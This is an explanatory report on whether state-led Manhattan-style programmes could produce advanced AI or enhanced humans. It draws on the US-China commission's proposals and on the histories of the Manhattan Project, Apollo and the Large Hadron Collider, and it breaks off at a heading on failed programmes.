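# State-led Manhattan-style programmes for advanced AI or enhanced humans: whether they could work, and which governments would lead

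## What is a Manhattan-style programme?

A Manhattan-style programme is a very large effort that a state starts, pays for and directs towards one technical goal, usually against a deadline. The name comes from the Manhattan Project, through which the United States built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Since 2024, American officials and advisers have talked of doing the same for artificial intelligence. Could such a programme produce advanced AI (AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work) or people with enhanced abilities? Would the first state to succeed be liberal, with free elections, independent courts and protected private rights, or authoritarian, with rulers who face no such elections or courts?

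### The proposal of 2024 and what became of it

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as a skilled person across nearly all intellectual tasks. Congress created the Commission in 2000 to report each year on the security implications of trade with China. The AGI programme was the first of its 32 recommendations, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The Commission also wanted the executive branch to have authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies (The Washington Times, 2024). The commissioners stressed public-private partnership but gave no specific investment strategy, according to Tong's Reuters article, *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*.

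The item overshadowed the rest of a long document. Hyperdimensional's *Questions unasked and unanswered* says it made every AI policy researcher's phone buzz at once. The Obsolete Newsletter called the evidence for it "threadbare", and that criticism has some force. The Commission judged the US and China "neck and neck", with the lead changing from one technology to the next, as quoted in The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*. But rough parity across many technologies is not evidence that China had entered a race for AGI in particular.

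The proposal still had backers in February 2025, when two commissioners, Randall Schriver and Michael Kuiken, discussed it in an interview published by Axios (*US China commission pushes race to AGI*, 2025). That month the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) cites his remark as one of many nuclear comparisons in AI policy. Wright was describing a race already under way, mostly among companies, so we can infer little from the phrase about whether he wanted the state to run it.

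By the Commission's next annual report the top place had gone to something else, a new federal body for economic statecraft, according to ANI's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. The report after that, USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), came out on 18 November 2026 with one chapter on China's use of data and another on its bid to control every layer of AI, from chips to finished models. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), a summary in Chinese, covers the main points of its 30 recommendations. The Commission now wants:

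- independent security reviews and time-limited permits for Chinese AI models in sensitive uses, where those models are ones anybody can download;
- proof from exporters of advanced AI chips to China that their sales will not use up manufacturing capacity the United States needs;
- a national initiative to manage federal data and treat data as an asset.

An AGI programme does not appear in that summary. In August, Kuiken had called a national data strategy "our most important" recommendation when speaking about a separate report on data, according to 观察者网's *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷：中国占尽优势，咱也得搞* (2026), a Chinese news site's retelling of a Reuters story. So the programme is no longer the Commission's main recommendation, and the Commission may well have dropped it, though it could still be mentioned lower down, since the source is only a news summary of 30 items. The commissioners also seem to see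 the contest differently now, describing a significant gap in computing power between the two countries that they attribute mainly to American export restrictions, according to UA.News' *US Commission* (2026). A country with such a lead has more reason to protect it than to start a crash programme.

### Four features

People in these debates often use "Manhattan" for rhetorical effect, so it helps to define the term by its features. A project counts as a Manhattan-style programme if it has all four of the following.

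1. A state starts the project and directs it. Approving or encouraging somebody else's project is too little.
2. One authority holds the main resources. For AI that means consolidation: putting the chips, staff and data of several developers under a single direction.
3. Spending is large against national income.
4. There is one technical goal, defined well enough that the people in charge could tell when they had reached it. A deadline usually goes with it.

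Past programmes offer a comparison for the third feature. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) puts peak spending on the Manhattan Project at 0.4% of US gross domestic product (GDP), which would be about $122 billion a year when the paper was written. Spending on NASA at the peak of the Apollo Moon programme came to about 0.8%, or $244 billion. No sharp threshold separates programmes of this size from smaller ones, but a project at a twentieth of the Manhattan share is a different kind of undertaking.

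The share of GDP measures how hard a state is trying, but what the state can buy depends on the absolute sum. In a mid-sized country with a $1 trillion economy, 0.4% of GDP is only $4 billion, so the country could make a Manhattan-sized effort at AI and still spend less than one large company does.

Berg and Ho, writing for the research institute Epoch AI, define such a project by three features: the US government initiates it, private AI resources are combined, and investment in computing reaches a share of GDP similar to that of the Manhattan Project or Apollo. These are nearly the same as the first three features above. Their definition suits their purpose, which was to estimate how much computing a national project could assemble, so they could take the goal as given and count only spending on computing. A definition that also covers other countries and human enhancement needs the fourth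 feature, because without it any sufficiently expensive support for a whole industry would qualify.

A Manhattan-style programme doesn't have to involve secrecy, military command or state ownership. The Manhattan Project was secret and run by the US Army, whereas Apollo was public and run by a civilian agency, and both relied heavily on private contractors. Berg and Ho likewise leave open how secret an AI project would be and how much it would rely on companies. Nationalisation is only one way to run such a programme, although state ownership is the feature people most often assume. A state can also direct a company's work through contracts or priority orders without owning any of its shares.

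### What falls outside the definition

Industrial policy is the closest alternative to a Manhattan-style programme. A government supports a whole sector and lets many organisations pursue many ends. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes the Chinese version in AI: an $8.2 billion state-led fund for start-ups, state-backed laboratories, pilot zones run by local governments, and subsidised computing. Even when the sums are very large and the intent is serious, nobody is responsible for delivering one particular machine.

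Research grants lack the state direction of a Manhattan-style programme, because the state pays but researchers largely choose the problems. In procurement, the state specifies what it wants, but it is only one of the supplier's customers, and the supplier keeps its own staff, equipment and plans. The contracting authority that the Commission requested in 2024 would, on its own, have amounted to long-term procurement.

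Regulation limits work that others start and pay for. The present American arrangement is weaker than regulation and leaves development with technology companies. In September 2026 the heads of six of these companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump, largely about internal and external safety audits, and Trump has encouraged "self-policing", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

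A private project can be as large as a Manhattan-style programme without being one. At the White House in 2025, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and the Japanese investor SoftBank announced a $500 billion plan for AI data centres, which has since met delays, according to Hindustan Times' *How China Is Girding for an AI Battle With the U.S*. Spread over four years, that would be $125 billion a year, slightly more than the Manhattan share in Berg and Ho's figures. But the companies direct the work, not the state, and their rivals keep their own chips and staff.

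### One clear case and one doubtful one

Apollo easily qualifies as a Manhattan-style programme. In 1961 President Kennedy set the goal of landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely before the decade was out. A single agency held the budget and directed the contractors, and everybody could see whether the landing had happened. At its peak, the spending was twice the Manhattan share.

China's AI effort is harder to classify. Chinese leaders speak of a "new whole-nation system", their term for directing state bodies, state money and private firms together at a chosen technology. USCC's *Chapter 3 U.S. China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) traces this approach to the techno-nationalist campaigns of the Mao era. The state clearly started the effort, but the evidence of consolidation is mixed. RAND describes a national network meant to pool computing across public and private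 data centres. MERICS's *China’s AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization* (first presented in 2023) highlights Peng Cheng Lab, a state-backed laboratory where firms and institutes train large models with shared resources. The laboratory somewhat resembles a small Manhattan-style programme, but state-owned enterprises, private companies and local governments each spend their own billions outside it, so there is no single budget to compare with GDP.

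Judging by its goals, China has a very ambitious industrial policy with some pooled projects, not a Manhattan-style programme. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers are not trying to achieve AGI and want to use AI as a tool. RAND's analysts had reached much the same view a year earlier. They concluded that Beijing wants AI to serve economic development and military strength, and that its targets concern the size of the AI industry and the value it adds to other industries. If China's leaders did make AGI the target and put the laboratories under one command, much of what a Manhattan-style programme needs would already be in place.

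The United States has a doubtful case of its own in the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme for AI in science. About 15 agencies have committed just over $5 billion to it, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. That is about 4% of what a Manhattan-sized programme would spend in one year.

### The first goal: advanced AI

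Most of the AI models at issue consist of a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure that combines them with an input to produce an output. The parameters start out random, so the output is nonsense until training adjusts them. A computer gives the model a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the actual word, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this over trillions of words. In later stages, developers often set problems with answers that a program can check, such as mathematics or coding problems, and adjust the parameters to make successful attempts more likely.

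All this takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, and compute is the word for the processing power that performs it. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. The compute in a training run is a simple product:

compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × fraction of that speed achieved × seconds of running time

Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), according to the estimate Berg and Ho use. Nvidia's H100 AI chip can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, though training runs achieve perhaps 40% of that in practice. At that rate, training GPT-4 in 100 days would have taken about 6,000 H100s. Grok 3, the largest model Berg and Ho knew of in mid-2025, took about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would require around 116,000 H100s over the same period. Their projection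 for a national project is several hundred times more computation than Grok 3 used.

Compute matters so much to this subject because governments can count, buy or requisition it more easily than any other ingredient. More compute has so far tended to produce more capable models. Developers also need electricity, skilled researchers and data, and data may be getting scarcer. According to 观察者网, the Commission's August 2026 report found that American companies had used nearly all of the open internet as training material, while China was collecting business and industrial data that can't be scraped from websites.

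A programme for advanced AI would therefore consist of data centres, power stations, a few thousand specialists and a long series of training runs. It is less obvious when the programme would be finished. In 2024 the Commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", then added that they "would usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". The first phrase could describe a competent colleague, while the second comes close to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best people in nearly every field. (Since autumn 2026 US officials have also used "Super Intelligence" much more loosely, as a label for AI in general.) A director aiming for the first standard might stop years before one aiming for the second.

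### The second goal: enhanced people

Human enhancement means raising a healthy person's abilities above what they would otherwise have been. The same device can be used for treatment or enhancement, depending on the purpose. A brain implant that lets a paralysed patient type is treatment, but it would be enhancement if a healthy analyst used one to work faster.

The genetic routes begin before birth. In embryo selection, a clinic creates several embryos by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), reads the DNA of each without altering it, and calculates a polygenic score, a prediction of a trait from many genetic variants that each have a small effect. The parents then choose which embryo to transfer. Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so that the change passes to descendants. Drugs and electronic implants work on people who are already born.

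A state genetic enhancement programme would need laboratories, fertility clinics, many willing parents and large databases that link DNA to measured traits, and it would have to wait about two decades for the children to grow up. Finding enough parents might be harder than finding the money. If each selected birth cost $50,000 (an illustrative figure), $122 billion would pay for about 2.4 million births a year, roughly two-thirds of all births in the United States. The programme could run out of volunteers long before it reached a Manhattan-sized budget, and so might lack the third feature of the definition while having the other three.

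### Three separate questions

Reaching either goal is partly a technical problem and partly an organisational one. Success depends on whether money and coordination can solve the remaining problems by a set date.

Judging whether a state programme would do better than firms requires comparing it with what would have happened without it. In AI this is a high bar, because companies are already spending heavily on the same goal. A state programme could reach that goal no sooner than companies would have. Even a slower programme could be worthwhile if it gave a government control over a technology it judged too dangerous to leave to competing companies.

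A state could be the first to obtain a technology without running a programme to develop it. If an American company built AGI with private money, for example, the first mover would be a liberal state. RAND's analysts expected China to remain at least a close second in AI. That would make it a fast follower, a state that obtains a technology soon after the first mover by copying or by parallel work. How much the first mover gains would then depend on how long the follower takes to catch up.

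## How were the Manhattan Project, Apollo and the Large Hadron Collider run?

People who want a government to build advanced AI often cite the Manhattan Project or Apollo as evidence that it could. Those who prefer that several governments build it together, in a "CERN for AI", cite CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva that built the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). All three projects reached their goals, but they differed widely in pace, budget and openness, and the managers of each changed their original plan.

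### The Manhattan Project: from a letter to an army command

In December 1938 chemists in Berlin found that uranium nuclei split when neutrons strike them. Each split releases energy and a few neutrons, which can split further nuclei in a chain reaction. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard saw the military danger and helped Albert Einstein write to President Roosevelt in August 1939, warning that Germany might be pursuing a bomb. Roosevelt appointed a committee to study uranium. The government's first funding, in February 1940, was $6,000, according to *The Manhattan Project*, the US Department of Energy's official history (Gosling, 2010).

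The effort stayed small for nearly two more years, mainly because nobody could show that a bomb would be ready in time to affect the war. In 1941 Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran Roosevelt's wartime science office, asked the National Academy of Sciences for two reviews, and both disappointed him. A British committee codenamed MAUD changed the outlook. It estimated that ten kilograms of uranium-235, a rare form of the metal, would make an enormous explosion, and that a bomb small enough for existing aircraft could be ready in about two years. The British had a specific plan but couldn't spare the resources to carry it out while fighting for survival. In October 1941 Roosevelt let Bush investigate whether a bomb was feasible and what it would cost, but kept the decision on production for himself.

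The United States entered the war in December 1941, and the larger commitments came in steps over the following year. The army took charge of construction in the summer of 1942, and on 28 December Roosevelt approved full-scale plants and $500 million. Funding grew as the physics became more convincing and the war more urgent, which supports Gosling's view that "no single decision" created the project.

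The Army Corps of Engineers got the job because it knew how to build large plants. Its first commander on the project, Colonel James Marshall, was so cautious that he put off buying the main site in Tennessee. In September 1942 the army put Leslie Groves, an engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon, in charge of the whole project. Within two days Groves had moved to acquire the site and won the project a higher priority for scarce materials. Berg and Ho compare the project's AAA priority rating, which put its orders ahead of others, with powers the US government still holds. Groves answered to a small committee with one member each from the army, the navy and Bush's office. Only the president and a handful of senior officials stood above the committee.

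Groves chose the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer to direct the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico. Oppenheimer had little administrative experience, left-wing sympathies and no Nobel Prize, though several of the scientists under him had one. He had to recruit physicists who refused to work as army officers and who doubted that a military chain of command could make scientific decisions. Groves conceded, so Los Alamos stayed a civilian laboratory under a University of California contract, with the army guarding the gates.

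### Several routes to the same material

The hardest part of the project was producing enough fissile material, meaning material that can sustain the explosive chain reaction. Only about one uranium atom in 140 is uranium-235. The rest is nearly all uranium-238, which behaves identically in chemical reactions and weighs only about 1% more. In the spring of 1942 American scientists had four possible ways round this:

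- electromagnetic separation, in which magnets bend a beam of uranium atoms and the lighter ones curve more sharply into a separate collector;
- gaseous diffusion, in which pumps push a uranium gas through barriers full of microscopic holes, and the lighter molecules pass slightly more often at each of many stages;
- centrifuges, which spin the gas so that the heavier molecules move outwards;
- a nuclear reactor, then called a pile, which turns some uranium-238 into plutonium, another fissile element that chemists can separate from uranium.

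In May 1942 Bush's scientific advisers tried to pick a front-runner and failed. They recommended pushing all four as fast as possible. The reasoning is simple when time is scarcer than money. If each of *n* independent routes has a probability *p* of working in time, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*

If *p* is 0.4, for example, one route gives a 40% chance of at least one success, three give 78% and four give 87%, while the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of routes. Groves reasoned similarly, though without the formula. When physicists in Chicago couldn't agree on a reactor design, he gave them a week to decide, told them that a wrong decision was better than none, and said they should pursue more than one design if none stood out.

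The formula makes the method look slightly better than it was, because the routes weren't fully independent. They competed for the same skilled workers and scarce materials, and some shortages could delay several routes at once.

In November 1942 Groves and his committee cancelled the centrifuge, whose parts kept failing from vibration. They moved the other three routes straight to full-scale construction, skipping the pilot plants that normally expose a design's faults. Groves told the chemical company DuPont to begin designing the plutonium works on 1 December, one day before the Chicago team achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction.

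The lack of a pilot plant soon caused problems at the electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Groves arrived in December 1943 and shut down its first unit because rust and sediment in the cooling oil had short-circuited the magnet coils. The first four units did not run together until April 1944, four months late. The gaseous diffusion plant, half a mile long, still had no working barrier. Oppenheimer had also warned that a bomb would need three times as much material as earlier estimated. By mid-1944 the project was spending $100 million a month, and none of its production methods was yielding enough material.

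Groves solved this by combining the routes. Philip Abelson, a navy scientist, had been working on another method, liquid thermal diffusion, in which heat drives the lighter uranium towards a hot wall. Bush had considered it too slow in 1942, but Oppenheimer brought it back to Groves's attention in April 1944, and Groves gave a contractor ninety days to bring a plant with 2,142 columns into operation. By early 1945 the thermal and gaseous diffusion plants were supplying slightly enriched uranium to the electromagnetic plant, which enriched it to weapons grade. The probability formula leaves out this benefit because it treats each route as a success or a failure, whereas at Oak Ridge several partial successes together produced enough uranium for one bomb.

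### Contractors and their engineers

Private companies did most of the building and operating. Stone & Webster constructed the electromagnetic plant and Tennessee Eastman ran it, with equipment from Westinghouse, General Electric and others. The magnets needed a lot of copper, which was scarce in wartime, so the army borrowed nearly 15,000 tons of silver from the US Treasury to wind the coils instead.

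DuPont took the plutonium contract reluctantly. It was still sensitive to accusations of profiteering in the First World War, so it accepted a fee of one dollar above its costs and offered the government all its patents. The project also benefited from the independent judgment of DuPont's engineers. In September 1944 the first large reactor at Hanford, Washington, started up, ran for a few hours and then gradually shut down. Xenon-135, a fission product, was absorbing neutrons faster than the reactor could supply them. DuPont had built in many extra fuel tubes, although some scientists complained that this was too cautious. Loading those tubes gave the reactor enough power to overcome the xenon. Without them, the plutonium bomb would probably not have been ready before the war ended.

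About 130,000 people worked on the Manhattan Project at its peak, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The National Park Service's *Leaders of the Manhattan Project* puts the total over five years at more than 500,000. The total is much higher than the peak because turnover was high, especially at the remote construction sites.

### The failure of the plutonium gun

Los Alamos met its worst setback in the summer of 1944, when it found that its gun design for a bomb would not work with plutonium. The gun fired one piece of metal into another to bring together enough fissile material for a runaway chain reaction, and it had to do so before stray neutrons set the reaction off early. This suited uranium. But plutonium that stays in a reactor for long captures extra neutrons, and some of it becomes plutonium-240, which splits spontaneously and emits neutrons. The two pieces of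 plutonium would therefore melt before they had fully come together.

The chemist Glenn Seaborg had predicted the problem, and measurements on plutonium from the Oak Ridge test reactor confirmed it. On 17 July 1944 the project's leaders abandoned the plutonium gun, which left the Hanford works, built at enormous expense, with no usable bomb design to supply. The historian Richard Rhodes calls that summer "a crucial point" in an interview published with the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *“Fat Man” Atomic Bomb*.

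The one alternative, implosion, was available because Los Alamos had let the physicist Seth Neddermeyer keep working on it when it looked unpromising. In an implosion bomb, explosives surround a ball of plutonium and squeeze it evenly until it is dense enough to sustain a chain reaction. Neddermeyer had struggled to make the squeeze symmetrical, and his superior had given the work low priority. Late in 1943 the mathematician John von Neumann suggested that much faster compression would help. According to the Department of Energy's online history, implosion turned from "an intriguing possibility into a difficult necessity" after the July decision. Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory that month, setting up one division for the explosives and another to design the bomb and experiment with implosion.

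In August 1944 Groves promised the army's chief of staff implosion bombs in the second quarter of 1945 if experiments went well and, with more confidence, a uranium gun bomb by 1 August. Germany, whose supposed bomb programme had prompted the American project, surrendered in May 1945. Los Alamos tested the implosion design in the New Mexico desert on 16 July, and the uranium bomb was ready almost on the promised day. American aircraft dropped one bomb of each type on Japan in August.

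### Secrecy, and whom it kept out

Most people on the Manhattan Project knew only what their own job required, a practice called compartmentation. Many learned what they had been making when they heard radio reports about Hiroshima. Gosling thinks this secrecy turned out to be an advantage, because it let Groves make decisions quickly with little regard for ordinary politics. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009), the secretary of war discouraged members of Congress from asking questions or visiting sites, and in February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department what amounted to a blank cheque.

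Secrecy hid the Manhattan Project's cost overrun. The project was originally estimated to cost about $148 million but ended up costing $2.2 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service, which drew on Hewlett and Anderson's official history of the Atomic Energy Commission. Few peacetime legislatures would have kept paying for a project whose cost had grown fifteenfold.

The same secrecy measures worked better against Congress than against the Soviet Union, which still obtained the bomb design. Oppenheimer had insisted that scientists inside Los Alamos exchange ideas freely, since dividing them would have slowed their research. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist with the British team, arrived there in 1944 and joined those discussions. He had been passing nuclear information to the Soviets since 1942 and continued until 1949, the year of the first Soviet test.

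### Apollo: a public deadline

In April 1961 the Soviet Union put the first human into space. On 25 May President Kennedy asked Congress to back a Moon landing by the end of the decade. NASA, which Congress had created after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite, took on the task. Its official goals for Apollo included American pre-eminence in space and the scientific exploration of the Moon, but only the landing had a deadline, and in practice that deadline settled most arguments about priorities.

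Kennedy set the goal of a Moon landing before NASA knew how to achieve it. Engineers considered three main methods. One giant rocket could carry a spacecraft directly to the lunar surface and back. Several smaller launches could deliver parts for assembly in Earth orbit. Or a single rocket could take two joined craft to lunar orbit. A light lander would then go down to the surface, return and dock with the ship that would carry the crew home. In July 1962 NASA chose the lunar-orbit method because it needed far less weight at launch.

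NASA compared the routes on paper and built only one, whereas Groves had built several. This was largely because trying routes in parallel provides information that analysis can't, and Groves needed that information more than NASA did. The laws of orbital motion were centuries old, and NASA's engineers could calculate fairly well what each method would weigh and cost. Nobody in 1942 could calculate whether a diffusion barrier would work, and the quickest way to find out was to try making one.

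James Webb, NASA's administrator, dealt with the president and Congress. George Mueller ran human spaceflight from Washington, and Samuel Phillips, an air force general who had managed the Minuteman missile programme, directed Apollo under him. Three field centres divided the technical work. Houston handled the spacecraft and crews, Huntsville the rockets and Florida the launches.

Phillips brought a method later known as systems management. Engineers divided the whole vehicle into parts and wrote down exactly how each part had to connect to the parts around it. Managers then froze the design, and anyone who wanted to change it had to show a control board how the change would affect weight, cost and schedule elsewhere. The procedure was tedious, but it stopped a fuel-valve maker from changing the valve without anyone checking the effect on another company's engine.

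Mueller saved time in testing. The Huntsville engineers had planned to fly the Saturn V one stage at a time, adding each new stage after the previous one had worked. In 1963 Mueller ordered "all-up" tests, with every stage live from the first flight. The rocket first flew in November 1967, and its third flight, in December 1968, carried astronauts round the Moon. Skipping pilot plants at Oak Ridge had been a similar gamble to save time, but all-up testing went better, helped by years of testing the engines and stages on the ground.

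At the peak, about 400,000 people worked for NASA and its suppliers, roughly nine in ten of them employed by contractors. Boeing, North American Aviation and Douglas each made a stage of the Saturn V. North American also built the main spacecraft, and Grumman built the lander. NASA kept enough engineers to judge the contractors' work, but finding a problem didn't guarantee that it would be fixed. In late 1965 Phillips sent North American a severe criticism of its management and workmanship.

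On 27 January 1967 a fire during a launch-pad rehearsal killed three astronauts in an Apollo spacecraft built by North American Aviation. NASA had filled the cabin with pure oxygen, in which ordinary materials burn fiercely, and the crew could not open the inward-swinging hatch against the pressure. Engineers replaced the hatch, removed flammable materials and changed the cabin atmosphere for launch. No American flew in space again until October 1968. Congress held public hearings and kept funding the programme. The accident showed the limits of systems management, which helped NASA trace the effects of a known change but not notice a danger that the whole organisation had grown used to.

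Apollo 11 landed on 20 July 1969 and its crew returned four days later, five months before Kennedy's end-of-decade deadline. The programme made six Moon landings, the last in December 1972.

### How large was Apollo?

The Congressional Research Service puts Apollo's total cost from 1960 to 1973 at $19.4 billion, or about $98 billion in 2008 prices. The Saturn V alone accounted for $6.4 billion of the $19.4 billion, about a third. The Manhattan Project cost $22 billion in 2008 prices.

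The Congressional Research Service puts Apollo alone at 0.4% of GDP, the same share as the Manhattan Project. This is a better comparison for a single programme with a single goal than Berg and Ho's peak of 0.8%, which covers all of NASA's work. The two sources also differ in their accounting, since the Service's 1966 figures ($3.0 billion for Apollo and $4.5 billion for all of NASA) imply only about 0.6% for the agency.

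However, Apollo took a larger share of federal spending, at 2.2% in its peak year against 1% for the Manhattan Project, which was less conspicuous within an enormous war budget.

Apollo's funding peaked in 1966, three years before the first landing, when the expensive development work was well advanced and the government was also paying for the Vietnam War. After the landing, NASA failed to secure more money and cancelled the last three planned missions. Kennedy's deadline had made it much easier to raise money for the first landing, but it gave Congress no reason to fund further ones.

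### The Large Hadron Collider: a machine with many owners

CERN is a treaty organisation. Twelve European states founded it, and it now has 24 members, according to CERN's brochure. Each member pays a share of the annual budget and sends delegates to a Council that decides on projects and money.

The LHC is a 27-kilometre ring of superconducting magnets that steers two beams of protons into each other at nearly the speed of light. Physicists search the debris for particles that exist only at very high energies. They particularly wanted to find the Higgs boson, the last undetected particle in their standard theory, because it helps explain how other particles get their mass.

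In 1977, CERN planned a tunnel for its next accelerator that was large enough to reuse for a successor. Reusing the tunnel saved money but meant waiting for the first machine to finish its work. CERN's *The Large Hadron Collider* (1994) lists the next steps: a workshop in 1984, a planning committee in 1985, scientific endorsement in 1990 and a Council statement in 1991 that the LHC was "the right machine". In December 1993, an external committee of 14 experts judged the design and costs realistic. By then, CERN estimated that the LHC would cost it 2.66 billion Swiss francs, and it was about 500 million short of what it needed to finish by 2002.

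The most likely source of money to cover the shortfall was countries outside CERN whose physicists wanted to use the machine, but those countries were unlikely to commit until CERN's members had approved it. In April 1994, 18 of the 19 members voted for a resolution supporting the machine and one abstained, as CERN announced at the time. The Council still wanted general consensus on the financing and hoped to have it by June, but agreement came only on 16 December.

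The members managed this by planning to build the LHC in two stages, starting with a weaker machine that had fewer magnets and reaching the full energy of 14 trillion electronvolts (TeV) only in 2008 (CERN, 1994). The Council would reconsider this plan if outsiders offered enough money by 1997. France and Switzerland, the host countries, promised extra contributions.

The Council also adopted strict budget rules. It would not raise contributions for inflation until 1998, and would then raise them by 1% a year while planning for 2% inflation. CERN would therefore build its largest machine while its real income shrank. Recommendations on the annual budget would need the support of a majority of members who together paid at least 70% of it. Germany paid 22.5%, so it could not block a budget alone but could with any partner paying more than 7.5%.

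CERN got the outside help it had hoped for. India, Russia and Canada announced contributions in 1996 and the United States agreed terms for taking part, so in December the Council decided to build the full machine in one stage, according to CERN's *LHC Milestones*. Much of this help came in kind. For example, American and Japanese laboratories built magnets that focus the beams just before they collide, and a Russian institute made magnets for the lines that feed protons into the ring. Contributions in kind are easier for governments to approve because the money is spent at home, but they leave the project dependent on suppliers that its director can't dismiss.

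The two largest detectors, ATLAS and CMS, had even less hierarchy. Together, their teams drew physicists from Europe, America and Asia, according to Europhysics News (1995). Universities and national institutes employed the scientists and paid for many of the parts, so each detector's leader had to rely on persuasion.

### Overruns, a bad joint and a discovery

In 2001 CERN told its Council that the LHC would cost about 20% more than the budget fixed in 1996. The laboratory had underestimated the cost of the magnets, according to Physics World's *Collider costs shake CERN* (2001). The full overrun was 850 million Swiss francs, about $574 million at the time. An external review blamed the managers and praised the staff and the design, according to Physics Today's *Recipe for LHC Success* (2002). One fault was that CERN had left staff salaries out of its cost calculations, which distorted decisions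 about whether to do work in-house or hire a contractor.

CERN delayed the LHC's start by two years, to 2007, spread the payments until 2010 and cut its other research. Its member states did not rush to provide new money, as Washington had for the Manhattan Project in 1944. Some physicists accepted that the laboratory had no future without the LHC. Michel Spiro, who led particle physics research at France's Atomic Energy Commission, found it "a bit frightening" to see a creative laboratory focus on one project for so long.

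Protons first circulated in the Large Hadron Collider in September 2008. Nine days later a single badly soldered electrical connection failed, and about six tons of the liquid helium that cooled the magnets escaped. Discover's *LHC's Repairs Will Cost More and Take Even Longer Than Hoped* reported that, based on a preliminary inquiry, as many as 29 magnets were expected to need replacing. CERN restarted the machine in November 2009 and, for safety, ran it at about half its design energy for the next three years.

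On 4 July 2012 ATLAS and CMS each announced a new particle that looked like the Higgs boson. Each had reached the usual standard for a discovery, an excess of events so large that chance alone would produce one that large about once in 3.5 million tries. The two teams had built different detectors and analysed their data separately, which made a shared mistake unlikely. The discovery came 18 years after the collider was approved. *The LHC Timeline* (Maiani and Bonolis, 2017), an interview with a former head of CERN, traces the project back to first ideas in about 1980.

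The LHC's history suggests that shared, open programmes are hard to start and hard to speed up, but may also be hard to cancel. The treaty and the long commitment helped the LHC survive a cost crisis, whereas the US Congress had cancelled a larger American collider in 1993. Openness brought in money and talent from countries with no vote on the CERN Council. This approach suited a goal that wasn't urgent, but a government that feared a rival would find it far too slow.

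### What the three had in common, and where they differed

The LHC isn't a Manhattan-style programme by the definition used here, because no single state directed it and the spending was tiny relative to national income. Discover puts its cost at $10 billion. Over the 14 years from approval to first beam, that is about $0.7 billion a year, or roughly 0.01% of the CERN members' combined GDP at the time.

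| | Manhattan Project | Apollo | Large Hadron Collider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $2.2 billion ($22 billion in 2008 prices) | $19.4 billion ($98 billion in 2008 prices) | About $10 billion |
| Peak share of national income | 0.4% | 0.4% for Apollo, 0.8% for all of NASA | Roughly 0.01% (annual average) |
| Workforce | About 130,000 at peak, over 500,000 in total | About 400,000 at peak, including the rest of NASA | About 10,000 scientists and engineers, mostly on other institutions' payrolls |
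| Duration | 3 years from army control to first test | 8 years from Kennedy's speech to landing | 18 years from approval to the Higgs result |
| Secrecy | Secret, even from most of Congress | Public | Public, with open publication |
| Who decided | The president, then Groves under a small committee | The president and Congress, then NASA | A council of member states |
| Sign of success | A nuclear explosion | A televised landing and a safe return | The same signal in two separate detectors |

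Each project had one organisation responsible for the result, and outsiders would know whether it had succeeded. Companies or universities supplied most of the labour, and the people directing them understood the work well enough to question it. The basic science was in place before the heavy spending began. Chemists had split uranium, rockets had reached orbit, and physicists had decades of experience with colliders.

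The Manhattan Project and Apollo each served one government customer and did not need millions of people to adopt the product, according to researchers quoted in Live Science's *Can Energy Innovation Learn From the Manhattan and Apollo Projects?* The LHC was in much the same position, because its users helped to build it.

The three programmes differed most clearly in whether they put the schedule or the budget first. Groves kept the Manhattan Project to its schedule and let the cost multiply. NASA also put Apollo's deadline first, with a large budget and a method chosen early. CERN's members limited their annual contributions, so the collider's start date slipped from 2002 to 2009.

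Apollo was both public and quick, so secrecy doesn't distinguish the two fast programmes, Apollo and the Manhattan Project, from the slower Large Hadron Collider. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, prefer Apollo as a model partly for its openness. They also describe it as a "whole-of-society" effort, unlike the narrow Manhattan Project. That seems overstated, because although Apollo paid for scholarships and produced useful by-products, NASA organised the work around the single goal of a Moon landing, and its funding dwindled once the landing was assured.

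The other two programmes built facilities that their sponsors still wanted to use. A civilian commission took over the Manhattan Project's plants after the war and kept making bombs, and the LHC continued to collide protons after 2012.

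## Why do other large state technology programmes fail?

The Manhattan Project, Apollo and the LHC are famous because they worked, so they are poor evidence of how often such programmes work. If governments launched twenty ambitious programmes and three succeeded, the success rate would be 15%, but somebody who had heard only of those three would put it close to 100%. The true rate is unknown because nobody keeps a register of every large state technology programme. DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, has a reputation as a model funder, yet *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history of its attempt to build thinking machines, puts the failure rate of its projects at perhaps 85%. DARPA takes long shots on purpose, so a more cautious government might do better.

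### What the data on large projects show

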